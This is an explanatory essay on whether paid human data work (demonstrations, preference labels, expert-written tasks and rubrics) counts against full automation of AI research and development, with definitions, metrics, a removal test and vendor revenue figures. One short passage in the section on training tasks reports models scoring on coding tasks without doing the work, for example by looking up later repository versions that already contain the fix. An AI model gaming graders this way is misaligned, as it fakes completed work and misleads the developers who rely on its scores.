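# Human text and human feedback as remaining inputs to automated AI development

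## What people contribute to training a model, and what full automation means

Companies that build large AI models now use those models for much of the work of building the next ones, such as writing code and running experiments. The models learned much of what they can do from material that people made, and developers still pay people to make more. Suppose AI systems did all the research at one of these companies, while thousands of paid people still wrote practice tasks and graded answers. Whether AI development there would be automated depends on whether the term covers this paid work as well as the research. Settling that requires knowing what these people do and how much of their work the next model could be trained without.

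AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of producing better AI systems. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide it into four activities: coming up with research ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. The second activity includes generating or collecting datasets for training and evaluation, as well as writing and debugging code. On a literal reading of that list, a company that has automated its coding but still commissions its datasets from people has automated only part of AI R&D. Chan and colleagues treat automation as a matter of degree, ranging from a researcher using a model to suggest hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers carrying out every part of the pipeline. Full automation is the high end of that range, where AI R&D continues without human work. People who use the phrase disagree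 about which human work it excludes, and much of the disagreement concerns data.

### Pretraining and demonstrations

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability that each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary comes next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next.

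The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, following a template from the EU AI Office. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text. This text includes Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages gathered by OpenAI's own crawler, source code, and material from partners. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, gives the same size bracket and adds physical texts that the company acquired. Most of the people who wrote this text were writing for other people, and many had finished before anyone trained a language model.

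Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of one country, it may produce a question about the capital of another. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that this happens because a quiz question in the training text is usually followed by more quiz questions. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into a useful assistant.

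The first step of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations, each consisting of a prompt and a good response. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but developers score only its predictions of the response, so it learns to produce responses and not questions. Lambert (2025), in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the number of demonstrations used for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, at about 10,000, most of them written by people for this purpose. That is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus.

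The amount of computing a training stage uses is therefore a poor indicator of how much commissioned human work goes into it. According to Lambert, pretraining the model underlying DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, took 2.8 million GPU-hours (hours of one graphics chip), and the later reinforcement learning took 147,000, about 5% as many. He expects post-training's share of computing to keep growing.

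### Preference labels and the reward model

People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either. Preference tuning uses this ability. A labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and this choice is called a preference label. Even when both responses are wrong, the label carries information about which is less wrong. Some early projects had labellers mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but used only their choice of response for training.

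The labels train a second model, the reward model, whose output is a single number for a prompt and response taken together. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Give each response a positive strength p, and let the probability that a judge prefers A to B be A's share of the total, pA / (pA + pB). Strengths have to stay positive, which is awkward for a network whose output can be any number, so write each strength as the exponential of an unrestricted score r. Dividing top and bottom by exp(rA) gives

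P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

With equal scores the probability is 50%, and with a score gap of 1 it is about 73%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 7 is meaningful only when compared with another score.

The reward model is trained to match the labellers' choices. It scores both responses in each pair, and the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the labeller's actual choice. If the model scores A one point above B, the loss is 0.31 when the labeller chose A and 1.31 when the labeller chose B, and the larger loss leads to a larger correction to the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on differences in reward. It also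 warns against treating the score as a measurement. The score reflects whatever the labellers were responding to in the pairs they saw, and real labels are affected by fatigue, ambiguous instructions and honest disagreement about values as well as by judgements of quality.

During reinforcement learning, the language model responds to a new set of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and the update makes high-scoring ones more likely. For InstructGPT, people compared responses to about 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning used about 31,000. No person reads the responses at this stage. The reward model scores them based on what it learned from the labellers' comparisons, and a developer can run it as often as the computing budget allows, so a modest part of the feedback process is already automated.

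### Tasks, environments and ordinary use

Recent models go through a further round of reinforcement learning on tasks such as fixing software or filling in a spreadsheet. In a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain describe this training using accounts they gathered from 18 people in the field. A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated setting, made up of the actions open to the model and whatever determines their effects. It could be a code repository with the tools to edit it, or a working copy of a spreadsheet program. A task adds a prompt with an objective and a grader that scores the attempt. In the repository, the prompt might ask for a bug fix, and the grader would rerun the tests that had failed. In the spreadsheet program, the prompt might ask for a table of revenue by region, which the grader would compare with a reference solution.

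People build the setting, write the objective, and write the test, the reference solution or the rubric (a list of criteria for grading an answer). They also have to close loopholes, because models find ways to score without doing the work. On a coding task, for example, a model can look up later versions of the repository, where the fix already exists. An interviewee told Barber and Denain that checking a grader against such tricks takes "many many iterations".

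Tasks also have to be the right difficulty. Common training algorithms compare better and worse attempts at the same task, so a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Some interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. When a model never succeeds, a second person may have to solve the task blind to show that it is possible. Developers' own staff do some of this work, and outside firms do a good deal of it, in a market now big enough to support specialists. OpenAI mentions vendors, and "experienced professionals" who helped create data representing real knowledge work.

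Users also supply data, mostly without thinking of it as a contribution. A prompt shows what the user wanted, and a follow-up complaint shows that the first answer didn't provide it. A thumbs-down or a choice between two answers is close to a preference label, though Lambert notes that companies sometimes use such choices only to compare models. OpenAI states that it may train on interactions with ChatGPT and its coding assistant, Codex, subject to users' settings. The sources Anthropic lists include chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, explicit feedback, and possibly data from its employees' use of unreleased models. The default setting affects how much user data is available for training. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* records that terms in force from 25 September 2025 let Anthropic train on conversations unless the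 user opts out, whereas previously the user had to opt in.

### Three substitutes

Developers have three ways of putting a machine where a person used to be, and current training mixes all of them with human data.

Synthetic data is training data that a model generates or rewrites. For example, a model can turn a few human prompts into many new ones and write the responses, which become demonstrations for another model. OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated such data for GPT-6 Astra.

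In AI feedback, a model gives the labels, scores or critiques that a person would otherwise give. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model picks the better of two responses using principles that people wrote. A model can also grade an answer against each item in a rubric.

A verifiable reward is a training signal that a program computes, for example by checking whether code passes its unit tests, whether a final number matches the correct answer, or whether a proof checker accepts a proof. No person or model has to judge the response, but the problem and the test still have to come from a person or an automated system.

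A model that writes synthetic text learned to write from human text, and a model that judges by principles needs people to supply them. So a developer can remove people from one step of training and still rely on work they did earlier, perhaps years earlier. The timing of that work matters when judging how automated the development is.

### Old data and new data, research and material

If people stopped contributing to training data, developers would keep the existing stock, the human data already written or collected, which they can reuse without new human work. They would lose the new flow, the human data that people must still produce for each new model. The effect would differ greatly between kinds of human data.

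Pretraining text remains almost fully useful over time, and developers can train one model after another on a forum post from 2009 without further work from the person who wrote it. The one drawback is that a frozen stock of text would contain no later events or software, whereas OpenAI collected some of the data for GPT-6 Astra as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before release. Demonstrations also remain fairly useful, because developers train a base model on them directly and it matters little which earlier model existed when people wrote them.

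Preference labels don't stay useful as long. A label compares two particular responses, and different models write differently, so developers prefer labels on the output of the model in training or a close relative (called "on-policy" data). Lambert regards this practice as important but poorly documented, so it is unclear how quickly old labels lose their value. Tasks become less useful as models learn to solve them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested that a developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time and move on to harder ones. As models improve, more of the existing tasks fall out of use and developers need new ones. Data from ordinary use is a flow almost by definition, though the logs of past conversations remain as a stock.

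The meaning of "full automation" depends partly on whether building each new model requires new human work. An AI system that built its successor using only existing human text and feedback would rely heavily on people's past work but need no new work from them. If it needed new expert-written tasks for each generation, its progress would depend on experts continuing to write them.

Some of the human work that goes into a model is research, as when an engineer notices that the model is weak at accounting, decides how hard the new accounting tasks should be, and runs an experiment to see whether they help. Other work supplies the training material, such as a forum post written by someone who was not doing AI research.

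The accountant who writes the tasks is harder to classify. She may know no machine learning, and a founder told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge and skill at prompting matter more in this job. Yet she decides what a correct answer looks like and how a program could check for one, and most people would call the same task development work if an engineer on the payroll wrote it. An Anthropic employee who debugs an experiment with an unreleased model is doing research, but may also be supplying training data, because the record of the session could be used to train the next model.

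Whether the company whose researchers are AI systems, but which employs thousands of human graders, has fully automated its AI R&D depends on which human contributions count. It has if only research work counts and grading is treated as an input material, but not if any new human text or feedback counts. If existing human text and feedback also count, no system descended from human writing could ever qualify, however long it had run without new human input.

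## Whether human data counts against full automation

Suppose a company whose researchers are all AI systems spends 10 billion dollars in a year on computing and 1 billion dollars on contractors, who write practice tasks, grade answers and record demonstrations. The company has fully automated its AI R&D if the measure is how many human researchers it employs. Its R&D is about 9% human if the measure is cost, since the contractors account for 1 of the 11 billion dollars. If full automation means that no human is involved, the company has not reached it.

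Each of these answers is correct about what it measures. Published definitions differ in much the same way, and few mention the contractors.

### Definitions that start from the researcher

In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". They divide the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). They don't mention annotators or purchased data, so the definition doesn't settle whether the invented company counts as fully automated.

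In their most automated scenario for self-improvement, the pace of progress depends entirely on how much computing power is available, or on how fast AI systems find ways to use it more efficiently. This wouldn't be true of the invented company if each new model had to wait for contractors to finish writing tasks. The scenario therefore assumes that AI development no longer needs new human data, even though the definition doesn't require this.

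One of Favaro and Clark's examples shows how easily this kind of work can be overlooked. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents running on Claude investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable result, and the agents closed 97%. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Favaro and Clark call direction-setting the only meaningful human role, so they seem to count the rubric as part of it. A contractor's rubric scores practice answers rather than research, but its author also decides what counts as success, so it would be odd to count only the research rubric as a human contribution.

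In May 2026, Clark used a stricter-sounding phrase, "no-human-involved AI R&D" (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*), which he explained as a system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously. He put the chance of a successor built without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's report that month, *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*. The invented company does not fit the phrase, because people are plainly involved. But it might fit the explanation, because its AI systems might be able to build a successor without those people, and the company might keep paying contractors because their work helps a little.

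A looser definition doesn't settle whether human data counts against full automation. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the idea as an AI system improving itself with "little to no help from humans". Whether a billion dollars' worth of help counts as "little" depends on how it is measured, because it is a lot of work but a small part of the budget.

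OpenAI names its milestones after jobs. It announced in its September 2026 post *Research acceleration* that it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Human interns and researchers routinely use datasets that other people made, so a company could reach both milestones while buying as much human data as before.

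Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an acceleration in AI progress without stopping it. In it, Tom Davidson defines a milestone, AI-human parity, by comparing two hypothetical versions of a company. One has its AI systems but no human researchers, and the other has its human researchers but no AI systems developed after 2020. The company reaches parity when both versions would make roughly the same research progress. The version without researchers still has human data, and Davidson expects AI systems to reach parity by relying heavily on it, including practice environments built from real software and millions of posts that explain today's techniques. He also expects experts to keep contributing for some time after progress starts to accelerate.

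Other definitions are broader. Eth and Davidson's, which Cunningham quotes, requires AI that can replace "any remote R&D workers at companies advancing the state of the art". An accountant who writes tasks from home for a data vendor works remotely on AI development, but the vendor pays her, so this wording probably excludes her. Holden Karnofsky's 2021 definition covers "all of the human activities needed to speed up" science and technology. It would include her as long as her work is needed for progress, regardless of who pays her.

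The clearest source for counting data work as AI R&D is *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. *When AI Builds AI* lists collecting data among the activities that make up AI R&D, and building simulated environments among a research engineer's tasks. By this account, data contractors are doing AI R&D. However, full automation means that AI systems are "driving" the entire process, and an AI system could arguably do that while relying on human contractors, if it decides what data it needs, writes the instructions and hires people to follow them. The same list includes designing and manufacturing better hardware, insofar as this improves AI. If full automation ruled out human data contractors, it would also have to rule out people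 working in chip factories.

### What the metrics would register

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI R&D Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, it uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would find a problem, decide what work is needed, and develop, test and deploy a solution without a person. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and had not reached AL5 in any of the work measured.

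Anthropic based the ratings on internal work records, including Slack messages. Such records would presumably contain an employee's request for a batch of accounting tasks but not the hours a vendor's accountants spent writing them. An index built this way could show AL5 everywhere at a company that still bought every task from people. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

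Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, two of which would give very different results for the invented company. The first is the number and seniority of AI researchers at frontier AI companies. They exclude staff who build products, along with business, marketing and legal staff, and don't mention annotators. The metric would not count an annotator at an outside vendor. Suppose a company counts the 50 engineers who build its practice environments as researchers. If it dismisses them and a vendor hires them to do the same work, its researcher headcount falls by 50, although people do as much of the work as before.

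The second metric is the capital share, which divides the cost of computing for R&D by all R&D spending, "including labour, compute, and other costs". Contractor bills for human data lower the capital share whether the company books them as labour or other costs, as long as it counts them as R&D. The invented company's capital share is 10/11, or 91%. The remaining 9% is the contractor bill, only part of which pays for human work, because the vendor also pays for software and keeps a profit.

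Chan and colleagues warn that the capital share can rise for reasons unrelated to automation, such as larger training runs or changes in the price of computing. Even if the invented company's contractors do the same work as before, its human share can change. If the company doubles its computing budget, the share falls from 9.1% to 4.8%. If the contractors double their rates instead, it rises to 16.7%.

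In a footnote, Chan and colleagues mention a broader version by Philip Trammell, the network-adjusted capital share. It would measure how far a process could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. Data contractors would count in full, as would people who make chips or maintain power stations. Replacing the contractors with models would raise the invented company's score, but the score could not reach 100% until machines did those other jobs too.

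Researchers who study self-improving systems usually ask who validates the improvements rather than whether the system uses human data. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and grades each method on this basis. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, a program or model produces the signal for improvement, and people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its improvements without human review. Nearly all the papers fall in the human-on-the-loop grade.

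This grading does not depend on who made the data. A system could train on 10,000 tasks written by experts and still count as a closed loop if no person checked the resulting model. Some of the papers study "zero-data" self-play, in which a model invents its own tasks. These methods start from a base model trained on human text, so "zero" refers only to new tasks. Chen and colleagues observe that every self-improvement loop depends on some signal standing in for human judgement. An expert's rubric is a human judgement written down in advance, so a company that buys rubrics can remove people from the review process while still relying on their judgement.

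### Reasons to count human data

Data work makes up much of AI development, and leaving it out can make a company look more automated than it is. Davidson thinks it quite plausible that a large part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress, meaning the same capability from less computing, comes from better data. If he is right, the people who improve the data produce part of the progress that automated researchers are supposed to take over.

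A second argument is that the contractors can do things models can't. A company that pays an accountant to write a task, when it could ask a model to write thousands, presumably finds that her task is better or that her judgement of the right answer is more reliable. If so, the company's AI systems have not yet matched people at an activity that improves AI systems. Toner and colleagues arrange AI R&D work in four rungs, roughly by sophistication and apparent difficulty of automation, and place data gathering on the second, below proposing ideas and setting strategy. That order may not hold for expert tasks. An AI system could become good at choosing machine learning experiments while still needing an accountant to tell it when a set of accounts is wrong.

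People care about full automation because many expect AI progress to speed up sharply once humans no longer set its pace. AI researchers that work ten times faster can't shorten the months human experts spend writing the next set of tasks, unless they also find a way to do without those experts. A definition of full automation that ignores those months omits a delay that matters for forecasting the speed of AI progress.

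### Reasons to leave it out

Researchers normally use inputs they don't produce themselves. In a drug trial, for example, volunteers take the drug and report how they feel, but nobody calls them researchers. If AI systems designed the drug, planned the trial and analysed the results, most people would say that the company had automated its drug research, even though the trial still needed human volunteers.

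The comparison with a trial volunteer fits well for users who click thumbs-down on a model's reply, since they report their own reactions and someone else decides what to do with them. It fits the accountant less well because she decides what counts as a correct answer, while a volunteer has no say in what counts as a cure. She is more like a specialist whom the drug company hires to design part of the trial.

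A harder problem is that AI development would also stop without chips and electricity, which people help to produce. If a company's dependence on data contractors means its AI R&D is not fully automated, then so does its dependence on factory technicians, and AI R&D could be fully automated only if the whole economy were. Counting only data workers requires a reason to treat them differently, and the best candidate is that a task or a rubric, unlike a chip, contains a decision about how the model should behave. This difference is real but one of degree, since chip designers also tailor their products to AI models.

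Human text that already exists should not count against full automation. If it did, no model trained directly or indirectly on human writing could ever qualify, and the definition would be of no use to someone watching for a change in AI development. Human researchers would fail the same standard, since a physicist learns from textbooks by people long dead, yet no one says those people are doing her research.

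For some purposes it is better to ignore even the new flow of human data. Chan and colleagues worry that automation will concentrate control over AI development in fewer hands and leave fewer people who understand it well enough to catch errors. The invented company's thousands of contractors do little to reduce either risk, because each sees only her own tasks, and none sees the training run or decides whether to release the model. A regulator who classed the company as only partly automated because of the contractors would overestimate how much human oversight it has.

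A strict definition of full automation can also distract from the effects of partial automation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised the AI R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI speeds up AI R&D substantially before automating it fully. Under that definition, a company that still bought human data could fall short of full automation for years while its progress accelerated a great deal.

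### Asking what people want and asking what they know

Developers pay people both to fill gaps in a model's abilities and to report their own preferences. An accountant might explain how to record a lease, but a more capable model could work that out from the accounting rules without asking her. A more capable model might also guess more often whether a user prefers short answers, but the user still determines whether the guess is right.

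Preferences also change, and new products raise questions that no one has answered before, so a stock of old preference labels would become a worse guide to what people want. A developer may also ask people because it believes they ought to have a say in how a widely used model behaves, even if the model could predict what they would choose. A town might automate every stage of road building and still ask residents where they want the road, and the building would be no less automated.

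New expertise from people therefore counts against full automation, but new information about their preferences does not. Suppose the invented company spends $200 million of its contractor budget asking people what they like and $800 million on experts who fill gaps in the models' abilities. Only the $800 million, which is 7.3% of total spending, can indicate that automation is unfinished.

A single label often mixes factual judgments with preferences. A doctor who grades a model's answer about a serious illness may mark it down because the dose is wrong or because it gives a bad prognosis too bluntly. Better medical knowledge would correct the dose, but how bluntly to speak depends on what patients want, and patients differ. If the doctor only picks the better of two answers, the data used to train a reward model doesn't record her reason. A rubric with separate items for accuracy and tone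 keeps the reasons apart, so a developer could automate the accuracy grading and keep asking people about tone.

The same split applies to choosing research directions. Favaro and Clark say humans are still ahead at deciding which problems matter. Part of this is predicting which experiments will succeed, a skill AI systems could acquire. Another part is deciding which results are worth having, and people may want to keep that decision however capable the systems become. OpenAI's remark that "people still set our research priorities" could be true because AI systems lack the skill or because people want to keep the decision. In either case, requiring a person's approval before deployment keeps the work below AL5 on Anthropic's scale, even if the person approves everything.

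### A removal test

Much of the dispute turns on a quantity that researchers could estimate. Suppose that a company stops receiving new human data, keeps all the data it already has, and carries on developing models. The question is how much progress it loses. Written as a fraction,

dependence = 1 − (progress without the new flow / progress with the new flow).

The company's dependence is 0 if it would progress just as fast without new human data, and 1 (100%) if it would make no further progress. The company keeps its old data, because nothing could meet a standard that took it away. It loses only new data that fills gaps in capability. People still answer questions about what they want, so the need for their preferences doesn't count as a failure of automation.

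The invented accounts are compatible with almost any answer. In one version of the company, AI systems write nearly all the useful tasks, the contractors polish a few, and stopping the contractors' work would reduce a year's progress by 2%. In another, the contractors write the only tasks still hard enough for the models to learn from, and stopping their work would reduce progress by 60%. In both versions, the company employs no researchers and spends 9% of its budget on contractors. Chan and colleagues similarly note that their metrics could show a high level of automation while a single activity that only humans can do holds back the whole process.

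Ajeya Cotra, whom Cunningham quotes, defines milestones for whole sectors of the economy in a similar way. A sector reaches adequacy when removing all the humans would reduce its output by less than 100%, so machines could barely keep it going. It reaches parity when removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the humans would. It reaches supremacy when removing the humans would raise productivity. The removal test applies her method to one human contribution and leaves the others in place.

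Her method also shows how far Davidson's parity is from full automation. He suggests that humans and AI systems working together at that point might achieve ten times as much as humans alone. AI systems alone would only match humans alone, so removing the human researchers would then cut the company's progress by about 90%. AI systems could therefore match people and still depend heavily on working with them. The same could be true of human data, where a small amount of expert input makes a large amount of synthetic data much more useful.

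If the invented company stops paying contractors, it can buy 10% more computing, and a fair test should let it do so. Otherwise the result mixes the loss of human data with a budget cut. The test should also give the AI researchers enough time to adapt. A company that loses its contractors overnight may do badly for six months and then build a replacement, so a short trial would exaggerate its dependence on contractors.

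The opposite error is to stop after one model. The first model built without new tasks can still train on plenty of hard tasks from the existing stock, but its successors will use them up. To use invented figures, a company might lose 3% of its progress on the first model, 10% on the second and 30% on the fourth. The result also depends on the field. A program can check whether code passes its tests, so coding may need little new human data even if accounting needs a lot. Removing one kind of data at a time can also mislead. Demonstrations may make up for missing preference labels, so removing both could do more damage than the separate results suggest.

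People would still have to choose a threshold. One person may call AI R&D fully automated only when dependence on human data is zero, while another may accept a loss of 5%. But they could agree on the measurement, and a new experiment could change both their minds about how close a company is to full automation. Researchers at METR took a similar approach to recursive self-improvement. They found that some people use the term for any feedback from better models to further improvement, while others reserve it for fully autonomous growth. In a paper with other economists, they avoided using it as a technical term and modelled the strength of the feedback.

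How much a company spends on human data is a poor substitute for the removal test. A sensible company keeps buying data until the last million dollars spent on it helps about as much as another million spent on computing. Its spending therefore shows roughly what a little more data is worth, but not how much the company would lose with none. For example, the invented company might get almost all the benefit from its first 50 million dollars of expert tasks. Halving the contractor budget would then barely slow it down, but ending the contracts could stop it altogether.

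## What developers still buy and collect from people

Developers' disclosures, data vendors' earnings, and contractors' accounts of their work show that developers of the most advanced models were still buying human data in late 2026, and that at least one large vendor was selling far more of it than a year earlier. Outsiders can't run the removal test on a real company, which would mean taking away its new human data and measuring how much progress it loses.

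### What developers disclose

The training summaries that the EU AI Act requires cover many developers in one format, but they are meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. For that purpose, a novelist may want to know what kinds of websites a developer copied, but she doesn't need to know how many hours its accountants worked.

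The template asks for the amount of text in three broad size bands, the highest of which starts at 10 trillion tokens. If a developer bought a million expert-written tasks of 10,000 tokens each, they would total 10 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the top band's minimum, so even a purchase that large would not show up. Maynard notes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that the bands often group very different models together. Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is in the top band for text, images, audio and video, and xAI reports using all six of the template's source categories, including user data and synthetic data.

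In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions its vendors and the professionals it worked with under the template's last category, "other sources of data". Elsewhere in the summary, it reports using private third-party datasets and specialised models that generate data for fields, languages and tasks where training data is scarce. OpenAI therefore pays experts while also generating synthetic data, but it doesn't give the amount of either. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI also described Astra as its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. Those models may have replaced some human labellers, but the description doesn't include a number.

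OpenAI says it did not train Astra on people's interactions with Astra itself, presumably because the model had no public users yet, but that it may have used their interactions with products such as ChatGPT. Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 5 on people's interactions with both the model and its other products.

Anthropic's EU summary for Opus 5 lists preference data but doesn't mention the people who supply it, and it names only physical texts under "other sources". Someone who read only this summary could easily conclude that Anthropic had stopped using contractors. Its system cards, the longer documents that accompany each model, contain more detail. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes the card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which Anthropic says it works with "data work platforms" whose workers do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to make a model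 misbehave). The passage gives no number of workers or labels. The Opus 5 card also has a section on crowd workers.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model's summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, partly because Anthropic doesn't list the services that collected user data or the models that generated synthetic data. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese model, a D+ on both counts and lists the summary for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 as still awaiting a grade. By the day enforcement began, the lab had assessed 39 summaries and found 20 missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*).

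### What they spend

Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruitment platform, now finds professionals to produce training data and test models. It had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. That implies 2025 revenue of about $361 million. About 91% of the first-half total, or $559 million, came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

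Mercor's gross revenue includes what it pays contractors. A Chinese digest of The Information's report (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*) puts the contractors' share at about two-thirds, which would be roughly $410 million for the half-year. Mercor advertises average pay of $111 an hour. At that rate, $410 million would cover about 3.7 million hours, equivalent to about 3,500 people working full time for six months. Since Mercor says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week, the average contractor would be working less than five hours a week.

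The true number of hours is probably higher. Some contractors stop the timer and keep working so that they appear to meet a time limit, and many wait for tasks unpaid. Bianet reports that in April 2026 Scale AI, another large data vendor, agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time.

Mercor's sales were running at about $2 billion a year in June and kept growing. In November its chief executive, Brendan Foody, claimed gross sales of $250 million for the latest month, a rate of $3 billion a year, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. Foody gave this unaudited figure while announcing a $750 million funding round. He attributed the faster growth of the previous six months to businesses that had begun evaluating and training their own models, so spending by the large AI developers may have risen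 more slowly than Mercor's total sales.

Less is known about Mercor's competitors. Surge AI supplies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, has passed $1 billion in revenue and has hundreds of thousands of gig workers, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article that draws on the magazine Fast Company. NDTV gives only a valuation for Scale AI, about $29 billion in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of the company. That valuation reflects what investors expected Scale AI to earn, so it is weak evidence of how much data developers buy. Demand may also be spreading to China. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two unnamed people who say Mercor plans an Asian office and hopes to sell to Chinese developers.

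Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* estimates that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on computing. It also cites guesses that data generation takes up around 20% of their computing, which would be $4 billion on a computing budget of $20 billion. If these guesses are right, developers may spend more on computing for data generation than on outside data.

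These purchases show that developers think human data is worth its price, but not that progress would stop without it. Mercor's revenue is also an imprecise measure of spending on training data, because some of it comes from expert-written tests that evaluate a model but may never be used to train it.

Rising sales could mean that developers need people more, or that each hour of expert work has become more useful. A rubric that once helped one person grade a few answers can now guide a model that grades thousands, so a developer might buy more rubrics even as models take over the grading.

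According to 茄子, Mercor expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, to rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. Contractor pay appears to make up nearly all of those costs, so it would fall from about 67 cents per dollar of sales to 44 cents at most. Mercor also expects makers of foundation models to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. Mercor prepared these forecasts for investors, and total spending on experts could still rise if sales grow fast enough.

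### From ranking answers to writing tests

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) draws on interviews with more than 30 data workers to explain why developers wanted more than rankings. Models trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Software was an exception because programs can test code. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies began paying professionals to write tests for this kind of work.

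The work now passes through several people. One writes a request and a rubric for judging the response, and another grades the rubric. Someone else may write a "golden output", the ideal response, and explain each step in the style of a chatbot thinking aloud. A clear explanation gives a model an example of how to approach a similar problem. Many projects also require "stumpers", requests that the current model gets wrong. One worker, a retail expert, was trying to find an inventory dashboard that the models couldn't build. Workers find stumpers hard to write because the models' weaknesses are uneven. For example, a model that can answer advanced physics questions might still tell a passenger to change between two train lines that don't connect.

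Problems written to stump models can become obsolete quickly. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester who trains models for Surge, writes problems he is confident no model will solve for two years. He then gives them to the latest version of ChatGPT and sees the answer within half an hour, Dagens PS reports.

In finance, the work has moved far beyond picking the better of two answers. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers for Project Mercury. OpenAI paid them $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models, which are spreadsheets for working out the effects of deals such as stock market listings and restructurings. A finished spreadsheet records many decisions that a preference label would leave out, such as which costs to include and how fast to assume sales will grow.

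For what it calls "world-building", Mercor has a team of lawyers, consultants or bankers role-play an office with its own email accounts, calendars and chat. Each team produces a hundred or more documents about one piece of business, such as whether an invented mining company should start building data centres. A second team uses these documents to write tasks that a model fails when working in the simulated office, along with rubrics and ideal answers. One team was called "Management Consulting World No. 133", which suggests that Mercor has commissioned many such offices.

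Transformer reports that recordings of experts doing their jobs are probably too unstructured for current training methods to use directly. For example, a spreadsheet might change after an unrecorded phone call, so the recording would show the new figure without the reason for it. A team that invents an office can make sure that the documents contain everything needed to solve the task.

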